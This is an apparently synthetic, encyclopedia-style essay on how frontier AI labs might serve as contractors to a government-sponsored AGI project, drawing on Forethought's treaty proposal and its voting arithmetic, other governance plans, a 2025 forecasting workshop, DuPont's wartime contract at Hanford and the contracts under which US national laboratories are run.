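# Frontier AI labs as contractors to a public joint project

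## What it means to contract a lab instead of absorbing it

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. A 2025 California statute, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. More and more companies will cross that threshold as computing gets cheaper, so the legal definition is broader than the ordinary one, which covers only the few firms at the very front.

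A training run produces model weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights, the code and enough computers can run the model. The weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and whoever hands over a copy still has the original.

A joint project is a program to develop frontier AI that several governments fund and direct together. So far it exists only as a proposal. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes one that the governments of several countries would sponsor and meaningfully oversee. It would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would contract one or more companies to train the models instead of training them itself. Forethought names Anthropic,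 OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates.

Contracting differs from absorption, in which a lab stops being a separate company because a public body buys it, merges it into something else or seizes it. Contracting has a longer record than absorption in American weapons work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for the wartime atomic bomb program, and the University of California supplied the managers and employees of the Los Alamos laboratory while the government owned the land, buildings and equipment. A frontier lab might work for a joint project on similar terms and remain a company. Whether it could, and how much the project would control, depends on what the contract transfers from one side to the other.

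### Four things that ownership bundles

Control of an AI lab can be divided, though talk of "nationalizing" AI tends to treat it as all or nothing. The 2024 essay *Soft nationalization how the USG will control AI labs* gives the traditional meaning of nationalization, bringing private assets under state ownership, and argues that Washington is more likely to choose from many smaller forms of control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, also treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a continuum. It places the real dispute over who has custody of the models, who can release them and who has the final say over their use. For contracts, it is useful to separate four things that an owner normally has together: the site and computers, the staff, the direction of the work, and the result.

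Frontier labs already rent some of their sites and computers. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public disclosed $417 billion in future leases of computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A project that moved a lab's researchers onto government-owned machines would be replacing one outside owner with another, which is a smaller step than it sounds.

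Contracting a lab differs from absorbing it in who hires, fires and sets pay for the staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* covers research centers that the US government funds and outside organizations run. Because contractors employ the staff, many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply. During the Second World War, people thought the government was too inflexible to recruit and keep scientists, and the report finds that this belief persists.

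A client can decide only what it wants delivered, or it can also give technical direction, which means deciding how the contractor does the work. US national laboratories fall somewhere between the two. According to the Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the research objectives and keeps the controls it needs for security, safety and the spending of public money, while the contractor handles day-to-day operations. (An M&O contract is the long-term agreement under which an outside body runs a DOE laboratory or plant.) The DOE's guide to these contracts quotes an early description by its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, which compared the relationship to that between "industrial companies and their branch offices". A branch office has considerable freedom in routine matters but very little in matters that headquarters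 cares about.

With most products, such as aircraft, either the client or the contractor has the result, but both can have a model's weights. "Holding the result" could therefore mean having a copy of the weights, having the only copy, or being free to use one's copy without asking the other party. A contract can grant one of these without granting all three.

### Five arrangements

Sorting by these four things separates arrangements that often go under one name.

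| Arrangement | Site and computers | Staff | Direction | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-run laboratory | Government | Mostly government | Government | Government | National Energy Technology Laboratory |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) facility | Government | Contractor | Government sets objectives and controls; contractor runs the days | Mainly government, on terms in the contract | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory |
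| Defense prime contractor in its own plants | Mainly the firm | Firm | Government sets requirements; firm designs and builds | Government takes the product; firm often keeps designs and know-how | Aircraft carriers that Newport News Shipbuilding builds for the US Navy |
| Purchase of a commercial service | Firm, or its landlord | Firm | Firm | Firm keeps the model; customer gets the use of it | Anthropic's Claude in US government systems |
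| Outright absorption | Government | Government | Government | Government | No frontier lab so far |

A prime contractor is the firm that answers to the government for a whole program and hires the subcontractors. The rows describe simplified types, which real cases don't fit exactly. For instance, the government-run laboratory in the first row has about 1,500 workers, including both federal employees and support contractors, according to the laboratory itself (NETL, 2026). Anderson wrote as its director in *Director's Corner* that it was the only Energy Department laboratory the government ran, and that contractors operated the other 16.

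The distinction between the first two rows is easy to miss. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025), a report on a forecasting workshop at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counts any laboratory that a government agency majority-owns as a "government lab". This groups Lawrence Livermore, which a private partner operates, with the Naval Research Laboratory, which the Navy both owns and runs. The definition is harmless for the report's purpose, but it obscures the most interesting case for contracting. A frontier lab whose staff ran a government-owned data center would count as a "government lab" even though every researcher still worked for the company.

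The table has no example of absorption because no frontier lab has been absorbed, and precedents in other technologies are scarce. Workshop participants received data on 35 past American innovations, and one remarked that the data included no cases of nationalization. Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe a scenario in which a private lab begins a model and a government lab finishes it. Even then, the transfer might include the whole company, only the team and its resources, or only the half-trained weights. If the state took only the weights, the company would survive but lose its main work, which could hardly be called "absorption".

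A government shareholding fits none of the rows. In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating the idea of giving US sovereign funds a 5% stake in the leading AI companies. Such a stake would give the public a share of the profits, but would not by itself transfer the site, the staff, the direction of the work or the result to the government.

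Contracting a lab also affects how the government pays for its work. Under cost reimbursement, the government pays the lab's allowable costs up to an estimated total. The lab exceeds that total at its own risk unless the government agrees to pay more. On top of those costs, the government may pay a fee, which can be fixed or depend on cost or performance.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 16.3* (2026), part of the main US procurement rulebook, allows cost reimbursement only where an agency cannot define its needs, or estimate the costs, well enough to set a fixed price. It forbids cost reimbursement for commercial products and services. An agency therefore cannot use it to buy ordinary access to a chatbot, but has grounds to use it when commissioning a model nobody yet knows how to build. Cost reimbursement also gives the government a closer view of the firm, because the contractor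 needs an accounting system good enough to show what the work cost and the government has to monitor the work as it proceeds.

### A test of control

Anderson-Samways and Delaney count a model trained by a private firm as the government's own project only if the government meets two conditions. It must decide whether and when development of the model starts and stops, and it must acquire the final model, which lets it decide whether and how to deploy it. They require both because AI can do harm during development as well as after release. They needed a definition that forecasters could score because they were asking eleven people to estimate the probability of such a project.

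To control training, the government needs only official authority to start and stop it. A company can do all the training, including choosing the data and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run). The company may also keep a copy of the model, provided the government can deploy its own copy as it sees fit. Regulating how the company uses its copy would not be enough.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney give two cases that fail. In one, the White House gets a daily report on a leading company's training run and can force a halt if the president worries about safety or security. The president never steps in, and the company trains and deploys its model unhindered. This case fails because the government never acquires the model, not because the president left the power unused. In the other case, a law requires companies to give the government a copy of any model with certain traits, such as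 militarily important ones, but the government has no part in the training. This case fails because the government gets the model but had no say in whether anyone should build it. Each case has what the other lacks, and they allow that a combination could pass.

I think the first condition is weakly worded because it does not distinguish the power to stop from the power to start.

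## Proposals to contract frontier labs to a joint project

Forethought's plan of January 2026 would have a group of states fund training runs, hire a lab to carry them out and own the resulting model. As clients, the states could start training runs instead of depending on a company to begin them, as they would if they could only stop runs. Other writers have proposed tying labs to governments by contract or a similar arrangement, but Forethought's plan is the closest to a working design, with equity shares, voting rules and a draft treaty in plain English. The plan is unfinished, and its author does not intend to develop it further and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

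### Nine founders and a contractor

Forethought modeled its proposed organization, "Intelsat for AGI", on Intelsat, the international project that set up the first global network of communications satellites. Five of the nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because they are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part.

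The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them, and each would invest in proportion. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages, which would help to pay for successive training runs. Companies and individuals could also buy from this portion and share in the profits, but only countries would vote. The draft treaty invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to join, so Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, could own shares in the project while its lab works for it as a contractor.

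The organization would pay its contractors for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Forethought hopes that runs of that size would attract companies to the work. The larger runs would also put the project far enough ahead of its rivals that it could slow down at a dangerous point.

Member states would ban other training runs above 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in the California statute, unless the organization approved them. To get approval, a developer would have to accept checks that its model could not automate much of AI research. Forethought argues, in a companion note listed in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), that a narrow limit of this kind would help to win over industry. A lab that did not win the contract could still train large models for other purposes, but only the contractor could build AI that speeds up AI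 research. The choice of contractor would therefore largely determine which company stays at the frontier.

The organization would own the intellectual property in the work, including the models. Its members could later vote to transfer those rights, and the right to sell the models, to a private company. A contracted lab would start with no claim on what it made and could gain one only through such a vote. The draft has no clause on the code and methods the lab would bring with it, which any lab would want to settle before signing.

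The draft treaty sets apart certain "major decisions", which need a two-thirds majority. They include:

- which lab gets the contract;
- limits on the model specification, the document that describes how the AI should behave;
- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights;
- whether to transfer intellectual property to a company;
- changes to the treaty itself.

A simple majority settles everything else, and the US has one on its own. Forethought chose this arrangement because it wants other countries to have real influence over a few decisions while the US runs the project from day to day. It thinks the US would otherwise refuse to join and the project would become too bureaucratic. Most of the contractor's instructions would therefore in effect come from one government. The draft does not list the contract's price or termination among the major decisions. Read literally, it would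 let the US dismiss a lab on its own but require a two-thirds vote to hire a replacement.

### The voting arithmetic

Whether the two-thirds rule restrains the US depends on who holds the rest of the equity. Votes follow equity, but unsold shares and shares owned by companies carry no votes. If the whole 23% is unsold or owned by companies, at most 77% of the equity carries votes. The US holds 52% of the equity, which would give it at least 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds.

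The total may be even smaller, because Forethought does not make clear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. Those countries would receive their equity without investing, and only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors. The table shows the US share of the vote under both readings.

| | 23% unsold or held by companies | 23% all sold to countries |
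|---|---|---|
| The 10% carries votes | 52 of 77 (67.5%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |
| The 10% carries no votes | 52 of 67 (77.6%) | 52 of 90 (57.8%) |

The US would no longer hold two-thirds of the votes on its own once other countries had bought more than one of the 23 points, or more than eleven if the 10% carries no votes. Even then, no coalition could pass anything without the US, since everyone else together never holds more than 48 points. If countries had bought all 23 points and the 10% voted too, the US and the other eight founders would have 67 of the 100 votes, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else.

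A second condition, that at least two-thirds of the founding members also agree, would bind the US from the start. Forethought includes it in its main proposal but not in the draft treaty. With nine founders, the US would need five others to agree. Its four fellow English-speaking founders would not be enough, so the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could block any major decision by acting together. Those four would hold 7.5% of the equity between them if the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally.

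The missing condition matters most for the contract. Forethought's main proposal mentions only alignment targets, the release of weights and deployment as examples of major decisions. The choice of lab and the transfer of rights appear in the draft treaty, where the weaker voting rule applies. Before other countries bought in, the treaty as written would let the US select an American lab, give it the commercial rights to the model and then amend the treaty without another country's vote. The omission is probably a mistake in a rough draft, and one sentence would fix it. But the members would choose the lab early, when the fewest shares have been sold, so the other founders would need that sentence in the treaty before they signed. Forethought's kill switches and split weights guard against a different risk, that the US government would ignore the votes and seize the data centers.

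### Other ways to tie a lab to a government

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between companies and allied governments in which the allies would have no votes. It is modeled on the F-35 fighter program, which Lockheed Martin leads with subcontractors from the participating countries. Allies in that program fall into three tiers, which reflect how much each country pays, how much technology it receives, which subcontracts its firms can bid for and its place in the order of access.

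Belfield considers decisions by consensus, by one vote per state and by votes weighted according to contributions, and finds that each risks deadlock or a US defeat. Washington would more likely consult its partners and then decide. The partners' leverage would come from the agreements they made before joining and from the threat to leave, taking their money, researchers or chip supplies with them. This is close to Forethought's plan on ordinary business, where the US can also outvote everyone, but the two differ on major decisions.

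The partnership would begin with a pilot. The members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a computing cluster in the US and train one frontier model with the help of private labs. They would then decide whether to pay for the next cluster, and on current trends they would face that choice every one or two years. If the pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips first to the partnership, and perhaps eventually only to it. Outside labs could still legally train frontier models, but they would run short of the chips to do so, which raises doubts about how voluntary their contracts with the partnership would be.

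Belfield also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five (legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse), second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one author's judgments. Belfield points out that the F-35 itself is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *The Project*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, that the US would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people thought it a good idea. He suggested that the labs might work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the danger had passed, the companies would be free to pursue civilian uses, as Boeing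 did when it used its bomber work to develop the 707 airliner.

Yet Aschenbrenner also expected the leading labs to merge "voluntarily", a word he put in quotation marks himself. Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon as separate firms, and a merged lab would have given up the independence that makes the comparison attractive. He adds that private firms make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one. By that standard, his plan is unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, because a lab that trains a model possesses the finished product.

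In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and money to contract with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defense orders, which would require suppliers to fill those orders before other work.

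Multiyear authority would matter to a lab because Congress normally appropriates money one year at a time, while a data center takes years to build and pay off. The recommendation doesn't specify who would direct the training or own the models, and it gives allies no role. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The Manhattan Project is a fair comparison at least for contracting, since companies and universities did much of its work.

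Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would keep development inside one or more companies and open their shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments. The host government would regulate the companies and could block a product or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalize them. Bostrom calls the result a kind of "dual veto", in which both sides have substantial power. He points out that the US government already has a great deal of control over defense firms without owning them, because it is their main customer, issues their security clearances, stations its own staff at their plants and can put its orders ahead of others.

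Bostrom's proposal needs no massive public funding, which is a large advantage over Forethought's. But no government commissions the AI model, so a government could forbid its release without having any right to a copy. Both plans sell shares to private investors. Bostrom's investors would own voting shares in the lab, while Forethought's would own non-voting shares in the project that hires the lab. Bostrom wants private owners partly because rich, well-connected shareholders in several countries would resist a seizure of the lab. He also notes that Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union from building a rival network, Intersputnik. Forethought's project would have the same problem with any country that did not join its ban on training.

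### Proposals since mid-2026

More recent proposals have mostly concerned who should own the labs or how many there should be. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial government ownership of AI companies. In October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called for full public ownership, arguing that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction.

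*AI 2040*, a July scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, publishing all AI research and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. A single contracted project would do nearly the opposite, by concentrating the most dangerous work in a few hands and keeping it secret. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the strategy of RAND, a research organization, is for the US to put off the choice and spend money now on keeping its options open, because nobody yet knows which path is best.

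### A forecast from 2025

The workshop behind *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* estimated probabilities for several of these routes, though only for a US-led project. Six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy met online for three hours. They were asked to assume that someone in the US had built, by the end of 2035, an AI system that made leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster, and to estimate the probability that a government-led project had built and acquired it.

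Each participant first made a private forecast, then saw the others' forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms. The organizers also showed them data on past American technologies. After a discussion, participants could revise their forecasts. The method does not force a consensus, and the organizers averaged the final answers.

The average was 34%, with a 90% interval running from 11% to 61%. The policy specialists were at 40% and the forecasters at 28%. Participants divided the total among five routes:

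| Route | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more labs | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalization partway through the work | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a private lab | 3% |

The probability of contracting lies between 9% and 27%, before counting contracts that the government forces on a firm. The range depends on how much of the 14% for a consortium and the 4% for government labs counts as contracting. A consortium could consist of private labs under contract or of labs that the government had merged into one. Some of the 4% also belongs to contracting, because the workshop's "government labs" include contractor-run ones.

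The difference between willing and forced contractors is also small. A lab would count as forced only if it were legally ordered to accept the contract, so a lab that signed under heavy political pressure would still count as voluntary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, might permit such an order, though experts dispute whether it would work in practice.

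The participants' reasons may be more useful than their percentages. Four thought the government would prefer a consortium to picking a winner among several strong companies. Four thought government laboratories were too far behind in talent and computing to do the work themselves. Four also thought the AI system might arrive before a slow-moving government had set up any project.

The historical average was higher than the forecasts, at 59% when all five groups of technologies were weighted equally. Governments had led 78% of the past megaprojects in the set but only 23% of the notable AI systems. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but mostly by small amounts, and their first forecasts closely predicted their last ones. The 34% therefore mainly reflects what eleven well-informed people already believed in 2025. None of them estimated the chance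 that several governments would act as the client together.

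## DuPont at Hanford

The US-China commission took the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build an atomic bomb, as its model for AI. That program contracted a single company, DuPont, to make its plutonium, an element that barely exists in nature. Workers had to leave uranium in a nuclear reactor for months, then chemically separate out the traces of plutonium. Between 1943 and 1945 DuPont built three reactors and the separation plants on about 600 square miles in Washington State. The Army and DuPont recruited nearly 100,000 workers for the job, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*.

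### Recruiting a reluctant company

The Army took over the bomb program in the summer of 1942 and chose the engineering firm Stone & Webster to build the reactors. Physicists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, who were designing the reactors, thought the firm too inexperienced. General Leslie Groves, who took command in September, agreed and turned to DuPont. The company normally designed, built and ran its own plants instead of hiring subcontractors, which *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible* (Johnston, 2011) gives as a reason it appealed to Groves. One firm could take responsibility for the whole job and keep it secret.

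DuPont joined the project in stages. In August and September it lent chemical engineers to Chicago for work that the Army described only as of great military importance. In October it agreed to help design a separation plant without knowing what the plant was for. It learned the purpose in November, when it sent a team to Chicago for a three-day review. This chronology comes from the *1943 Memorandum Construction* (1943), which the government, the university and DuPont agreed on nine months into the work. The team found serious difficulties but nothing that ruled the project out. DuPont then suggested that the government compare plutonium with two other ways of making bomb material before committing. Three DuPont employees sat on the five-member committee that made the comparison, and in December the government asked DuPont again.

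The company's managers had resisted but not refused, according to *Input From DuPont*, a short history of this stage of the project. DuPont's experience was in chemistry, and no industrial firm in the country had worked with nuclear physics. By September 1943 scientists had made only about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, while the plant was supposed to make about a pound a day. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, later compared the job to perpetual motion, in a remark quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*.

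Carpenter also feared an accident that could devastate the surrounding area. According to the memorandum, if the cooling water stopped and the safety devices failed, the remaining water would start to boil within three seconds, and the uranium might vaporize, burst the reactor and burn to radioactive smoke.

DuPont also had a reputation to protect. It had supplied 40% of the gunpowder the Allies used in the First World War, and critics had accused it of encouraging the war for profit. Groves appealed to patriotism and to the president's wishes. He recalled in his memoir, excerpted on the blog Isegoria, that DuPont's directors arrived at their board meeting to find papers face down on the table and were asked not to look at them. Carpenter explained that the executive committee recommended taking the contract. The company signed a preliminary letter contract on 21 December 1942 and the full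 contract in November 1943.

### The terms

The government paid all of DuPont's costs, including a share of its general administrative expenses, and covered any losses. DuPont kept the staff on its own payroll and pay scales, which were 1.5 to 2.5 times what the government or a university paid for equivalent work. It asked to keep them on its payroll because the engineers it lent in the summer had been put on university salaries, without DuPont's benefits.

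DuPont wanted no profit and no patent rights. Its contract included a one-dollar fee "for purely legal reasons", Groves writes in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025). The government owned the plutonium and took full responsibility for it as soon as DuPont delivered it on the site. According to *DuPont Joins the Team*, DuPont could leave nine months after the war ended and vowed to stay out of the bomb business afterward.

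The government also bore the risks of the work. The Aerospace Corporation's *Authority Review* (1985), a study for the Energy Department of who was liable for old uranium sites, quotes the letter contract. In the contract, the parties recognized that DuPont had no experience in the field, would depend wholly on the War Department's data and could not take responsibility for its accuracy. The government agreed to indemnify the company against any loss from the work, including from deaths and property damage.

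Groves explained that ordinary insurance was impossible because insurers would have had to share the secret widely to spread the risk, and nobody could estimate how large the damage might be or when it would appear. He had in mind the women who painted luminous watch dials during the First World War, whose radiation injuries took years to show. The government therefore set up a special fund, under DuPont's control, to pay claims for many years. President Roosevelt initialed a letter approving the arrangement.

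The Army could offer such terms because the First War Powers Act of 1941 let it sign contracts without regard to other contract law. Groves still had to persuade the comptroller general, the government's chief auditor, to accept them.

Sources disagree on how much of its dollar DuPont collected, and when. The Hanford Site's *Gilbert Church*, a page for students, reports that DuPont was paid 67 cents because it finished early. Groves recalled that the government paid the full dollar soon after Japan's surrender, and that government auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract's term had not run out. TIME reported in 1950 that the government had not paid until the month before, because the contract took so long to terminate.

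Groves's version is the most convincing because it accounts for both figures. DuPont received a dollar, and was left with 67 cents if it returned the 33 cents the auditors asked for. The 1950 payment may have been the final settlement of the same account. The students' page probably gives the wrong reason, since the contract ended early but DuPont started up the first reactor slightly behind schedule.

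### Who decided what

On paper, DuPont recommended a design, the University of Chicago concurred and the government accepted it. The university had to agree to every major technical decision, and to the essential details of operating procedure, before DuPont acted. The Army decided the project's scale and purpose. For example, DuPont drew up a schedule showing how soon one, two, three or four reactors could deliver the plutonium, and the Army's contracting officer chose three.

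In practice DuPont had more say than this procedure suggests. It put the work in a new unit of its Explosives Department, according to SNAC's *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Company. Atomic Energy Division* (2016), and sent Crawford Greenewalt, a chemical engineer who had managed the development of nylon, to deal with Chicago. Johnston describes how Chicago's early plans alarmed the company. One pilot design would have run for a month, cooled for a week or two and then been taken apart with a remote-controlled saw to recover the uranium. DuPont's engineers preferred a plant that could run continuously. They based theirs on a water-cooled design by another Chicago group, under the physicist Eugene Wigner, so the central idea still came from the scientists.

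DuPont overrode Chicago on where to put the pilot reactor. The university had planned to build it in a forest outside the city, and Arthur Compton, who directed the laboratory, considered the site safe. Greenewalt found that 8,750 people lived within five miles of the site, about as far as an accident might spread lethal radiation. DuPont moved the reactor to Tennessee without consulting Compton, and Groves backed the move. The company built the pilot reactor but declined to operate it, partly to avoid the liability, so the university ran it.

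Wigner came to resent the arrangement. In August 1943 Groves set up a committee to hear the complaints, and Wigner told it that DuPont had taken charge, stopped cooperating and delayed the project by four months. The committee praised DuPont but recommended a second line of reactors, moderated with heavy water, under a different contractor. Groves approved only a small experimental heavy-water reactor, which was all that DuPont thought worth building.

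DuPont could not always avoid an instruction it disliked, but it could limit its part in the work. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, wanted the Hanford reactors to also make polonium for the bomb's trigger. Greenewalt objected in writing to adding new tasks. Groves forwarded the request anyway, and DuPont put the necessary material in its reactors but left the refining to Los Alamos.

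### The spare fuel channels

At Hanford, the uranium sat in aluminum tubes that ran through a large block of graphite, and cooling water flowed around the uranium. The chain reaction depends on neutrons, particles that split uranium atoms, which releases more neutrons. The reaction dies out if *k*, the ratio of each generation of neutrons to the one before, falls below 1. Cooling water, aluminum and control rods all absorb neutrons and lower *k*, so a reactor needs a margin above 1, which extra fuel can supply.

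The memorandum of September 1943 describes a reactor with about 1,500 tubes and warns that by-products of the reaction might "poison" the reactor by absorbing neutrons. DuPont eventually built the reactors with 2,004 tubes, although some scientists objected to its "excessive caution", according to *The Manhattan Project*.

Operators started the first reactor, B, on 26 September 1944. When they raised the power, the reaction faded and stopped. It recovered after a pause and then faded again. John Wheeler, a physicist who worked with DuPont, inferred from the timing that the cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as another by-product decays and itself decays within hours. In the museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, DuPont's liaison with the Chicago physicists, said that xenon-135 absorbs neutrons about 70 times as readily as the strongest absorber then known.

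DuPont responded by loading more fuel. About 400 of the spare tubes still lacked water fittings, so the work took until December. The reactor reached its full design power in February 1945 with 2,002 tubes in use. Greenewalt later said, in the museum's *The Control Room*, that the extra reactivity "was the thing that saved us".

Participants disagree about who deserves credit for the extra tubes. *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Bankoff, 2004) credits Hood Worthington, who led DuPont's design work and added a margin of one-third, as was normal practice in chemical engineering. Babcock remembered that he and Wheeler pressed for the tubes and that the company's manufacturing managers grudgingly accepted a week's delay. A comic poem by DuPont colleagues credits George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, with demanding "stuff to spare" in case the scientists had miscalculated.

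Graves called part of the story "mythology". In the museum's *George Graves's Interview*, he explained that Chicago had asked for extra tubes. DuPont's chief engineer had said he would accept no more changes, but the company made this one because the plant might not have worked without it. Graves and Greenewalt then insisted on keeping a 10% safety margin on top of Chicago's new figure.

His account gives DuPont the least credit, but even in his account the reactor needed the extra tubes DuPont added. If 2,004 tubes included a 10% margin, Chicago's last design had about 1,820. Bankoff, who worked on the reactor, recalled that it settled at steady power with around 1,950 tubes, more than Chicago had asked for and fewer than DuPont had built.

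Babcock thought that without the extra tubes, each reactor would have made perhaps 100 grams of plutonium a day instead of 250 until operators found ways to burn off other impurities. Hanford made barely enough for the July 1945 test and the Nagasaki bomb, so both would very likely have come later.

DuPont was well placed to insist on a margin because it employed its own designers, it had a physicist at hand who shared the worry, and the government was paying for the tubes. A fixed-price contractor would have had to pay for them itself.

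Independence also had drawbacks. Chicago's physicists thought DuPont's strict standards slowed the work, and dividing the work between two contractors may have deprived the project of an early warning about reactor poisoning. Babcock and Wheeler had gone to Tennessee to look for signs of it in the pilot reactor, but the operators had not calibrated their instruments well enough to show any. Babcock decided not to press them because he needed to stay on good terms with them.

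### Leaving and coming back

DuPont left Hanford in 1946, and General Electric took over the government's reactors. Four years later the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had replaced the Army, asked DuPont to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb at Savannah River, South Carolina. The company again agreed to work for all its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and to give the government the patents and discoveries. Greenewalt, by then DuPont's president, wrote to the stockholders that the company had not wanted the job and took it only after assurances "from highest governmental sources" that it was vital.

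According to TIME, DuPont still feared being called a merchant of death. The government was also pursuing three antitrust suits to break up the company, and the columnist Arthur Krock remarked on the paradox of trying to make DuPont bigger and smaller at the same time. Although DuPont had vowed to leave the bomb business, it ran Savannah River until 1989.

### Would a frontier lab work for a dollar?

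The war made the nominal fee possible by giving DuPont a patriotic reason to accept it and the Army the legal freedom to offer unusual terms. No frontier lab is in that position today, but Savannah River suggests that total war is not essential. Although the US was fighting in Korea in 1950, Greenewalt based the decision on the government's assurance that the plant was vital. A lab's leaders might respond to a similar assurance about AI.

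DuPont also had a reputation to repair, because it had been called one of the "merchants of death". Ackerman's complaint about oligarchs owning AI companies is much like that charge, and a lab could answer it by giving up its profit on government work.

Only the government had a use for Hanford's plutonium, and it also supplied the uranium, whereas frontier labs have many customers. Forethought's proposed ban on other large training runs would move the market toward a single buyer, but only for AI that can automate AI research.

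Even with a single buyer, a lab would not be as indifferent to the product as DuPont was. DuPont refused the patents, avoided side projects and left when it could, although Wigner suspected it of wanting to monopolize the nuclear industry. It was glad for the government to own the plutonium and the radioactive waste. A lab would be handing over what it sells. It would also have to repay investors and, in Anthropic's case, pay for enormous leases. Cost reimbursement might cover the computers a project used, but a one-dollar fee would give investors no real return.

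DuPont could lend its people because it had other businesses for them to return to. Alphabet could do something similar with Google DeepMind's staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent, so a project that took most of their researchers would take up most of each company unless they also kept a commercial business running. Alphabet's researchers would also return with knowledge that its own AI products could use, whereas DuPont, a nylon maker, had little use for what its staff learned about producing plutonium.

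DuPont was new to nuclear physics when it came to Hanford, and the government had the Chicago laboratory to supply the science and check the designs. By contrast, a frontier lab working as a contractor would be the party that understood the technology best. The client would have to find reviewers elsewhere, perhaps in a rival lab or a public institute, and give them enough access to catch mistakes.

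## How national laboratories and defense firms are contracted

During the war, DuPont worked at Hanford under a type of contract that Congress later carried into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the DOE Office of Science. The Energy Department still uses it. The government spent almost $19 billion on 22 of these management and operating (M&O) contracts in fiscal 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016). Contractors run 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories.

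All 16 are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), of which the Congressional Research Service counted 41 in February 2026. An agency may sponsor such a center only for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. A center may see sensitive government data and other companies' proprietary information. In return, it must work in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose its activities to its sponsor. It may not use its access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts, but that ban does not cover its parent organization. A frontier lab could therefore run a center through a subsidiary and keep its other business, if it could separate the two.

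A joint project would need time to create a center. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, which proposes a center to evaluate AI models, estimates that recent centers took about 18 months to set up. It favors a center partly because senior AI researchers earn at least five times the pay cap for most federal employees.

### Inside an M&O contract

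The Energy Department usually contracts with a company that exists only to run the laboratory. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) lists such operators for 11 of the 16 laboratories, including Triad National Security at Los Alamos. At the other five, a university or the research nonprofit Battelle holds the contract in its own name.

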